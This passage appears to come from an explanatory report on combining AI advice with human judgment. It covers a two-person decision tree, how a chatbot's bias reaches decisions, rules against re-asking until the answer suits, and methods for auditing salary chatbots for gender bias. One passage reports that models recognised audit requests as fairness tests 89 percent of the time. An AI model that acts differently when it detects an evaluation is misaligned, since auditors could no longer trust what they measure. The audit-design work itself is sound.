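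A simple model explains the difference. Let h be the accuracy of people working alone and a the accuracy of the AI. When the AI contradicts them, people adopt correct advice at rate c and wrong advice at rate w. If human and AI errors are independent,

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ac

The first term covers cases where both are right at the start. The second covers people who reject wrong advice, and the third covers people who adopt correct advice. In the tree, a second person with accuracy h settles the disagreements:

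accuracy with the tree = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The tree outperforms advice if a second person settles disagreements better than the first person does after seeing the advice. Across the datasets, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34 percent of the time, while a second person sided with the correct AI 71 percent of the time. Advice worked better when the AI was wrong, because people kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. But disagreements in which the AI was right were more common (21 percent of all cases, compared with 13 percent), so the tree did better overall.

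Advice can do better than the tree when people are good at telling correct advice from wrong, or when the AI is much more accurate than they are and they mostly follow it. In a test of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so asking a second person was little better than tossing a coin. Three of the seven versions that gave people explanations with the AI's advice did better than the tree.

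Berger and colleagues measured accuracy, but the tree's effect on bias follows from similar arithmetic. Suppose each person chooses option A with probability p, and the AI independently recommends it with probability q. The tree then works like a majority vote of two people and the AI, and chooses A with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With the tree, half of the AI's bias reaches people's decisions if they are evenly split, so a 5-point lean adds 2.5 points. If they are not evenly split, less than half does. With ordinary advice, the fraction that reaches their decisions is the rate at which they accept advice that contradicts them. When people are evenly split, the tree therefore passes on less bias than ordinary advice only if they would otherwise accept more than half of the advice that contradicts them.

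The tree prevents selective adherence because nobody chooses whether to follow the AI. However, people cast two of the three votes, so a bias they share can determine the decision.

### Rules for asking

To stop people from asking until they get the answer they want, an organization can decide in advance how many times to ask and how to combine the answers. In the earlier salary example, if the rule were to use the first answer or the average of five, the employer's figure would be 2 percent below the market rate on average, instead of 7.8 percent.

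For yes-or-no questions, fixing the number of tries is not enough, because taking the majority answer can amplify the adviser's bias. Reporting that the adviser answered yes in three of five tries avoids this, but the person must still decide how to use that information.

The rule should also fix the prompt's wording, since users could otherwise try different prompts until one gives the answer they want. Any effect of a single wording would bias everyone's answers in the same way, so it is safer to choose several wordings in advance and average the answers. Users also need a way to correct a factual mistake and ask again, preferably with a record of the earlier answers. They could still consult a different chatbot privately.

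### Auditing the adviser

Yorke found that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, and that guidance from UK audit offices recommends testing consistency by running the same prompt several times. Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how to measure disagreement between runs.

Suppose a company wants to audit a chatbot that recommends salaries. It writes 200 candidate profiles and makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) uses the same method for financial advice in India, with pairs that differ only in gender or caste. The company then sends each version to the chatbot in 20 separate conversations, which gives 8,000 answers.

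For each profile, the auditor subtracts the average answer for the woman from the average for the man. The mean of these 200 gaps estimates the lean. The standard deviation among answers to the same version estimates the spread, s. Gaps differ between profiles partly because the name matters more for some candidates and partly because of noise:

variance of the measured gaps = τ² + 2s²/R

where R is the number of runs per version and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps. With N profiles, the standard error of the lean is the square root of (τ² + 2s²/R)/N.

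Suppose the average gap is $3,000 in favor of men, s is $5,000 and τ is $2,000. The standard error is then about $180, so the 95 percent margin of error is about $350. Running each version 100 times instead of 20 would cut the standard error only to $150. Using 1,000 profiles with 20 runs each would take the same number of queries and cut it to about $80. Repeated runs are necessary to measure the spread, but beyond a certain point, adding profiles improves the estimate of the lean more than adding runs does.

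An audit's design can affect a model's answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant racial difference after they corrected for the number of tests. But being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial difference in rankings. The margin of error was too wide to be sure that the effect of being listed first was larger.

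When the models compared four identical applications side by side, they always ranked them as tied. When they were asked afterwards what the request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore send each version separately, or mix the versions in with candidates of varying quality and vary the order.

Finding no bias also means little unless the audit could have detected it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their data and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

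The auditor should repeat the test with several wordings and keep the cases where the answers disagree. Dropping those cases would make the chatbot look more accurate and hide the variability the audit is supposed to measure.

### An experiment with four advisers

The audit describes the answers, so testing for amplification also requires people. Adam and colleagues offer a useful model, because they combined biased and unbiased advice with two styles of presentation and included a group without AI. A test of amplification would vary consistency instead of style. The company in the example could build the four advisers from its recorded answers:

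| Adviser | What participants see for each candidate |
|---|---|
| Biased and variable | A randomly chosen recorded answer |
| Biased and consistent | The average of the 20 recorded answers |
| Unbiased and variable | A randomly chosen answer, after adding $1,500 for women and subtracting $1,500 for men |
| Unbiased and consistent | The average answer, with the same adjustment |

The two biased advisers then have the same $3,000 gap, and the two unbiased ones have none. The company randomly assigns each participant to one adviser. Participants set offers for many candidates, seeing only one version of each profile. Each participant with a variable adviser needs separate random draws, because chance errors would become a shared bias if everyone saw the same draws. A fifth group without advice would show the participants' own bias.

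The outcome is the gap between the average final offers to men and women. These are some patterns that the experiment could find, with invented figures:

| Pattern | Unbiased, consistent | Unbiased, variable | Biased, consistent | Biased, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People pass on part of the bias, and variability has no effect | $0 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Variability weakens the bias | $0 | $0 | $1,500 | $500 |
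| Variability creates a separate bias | $0 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Variability strengthens the adviser's bias | $0 | $0 | $1,500 | $2,500 |

In the last two rows, variability amplifies the bias, because the variable biased adviser leads to a gap $1,000 larger than the consistent one does. If the extra $1,000 also appears with unbiased advice, people are probably using the variation in the advice to favor men themselves, for instance by accepting high figures more readily for men than for women. If it appears only with biased advice, variability is strengthening the adviser's own bias. A final gap above $3,000 would also be amplification relative to the adviser's average answer.

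If the gap has a standard deviation of $3,000 across participants, detecting a $1,000 difference between the two biased advisers would require about 140 people per group. Testing whether that difference depends on the adviser's bias would require about 280 per group.

A version with one answer per candidate would test selective adherence but not repeated asking. In a second version, participants could ask as often as they liked and earn a bonus for hiring at low salaries. The consistent advisers would repeat their first figure, and the variable ones would draw a new one each time. If amplification appeared only in the second version, a limit on queries would be a more promising remedy than a warning. The company could repeat the experiment with the limit in place to see whether the difference between the two biased advisers shrinks.
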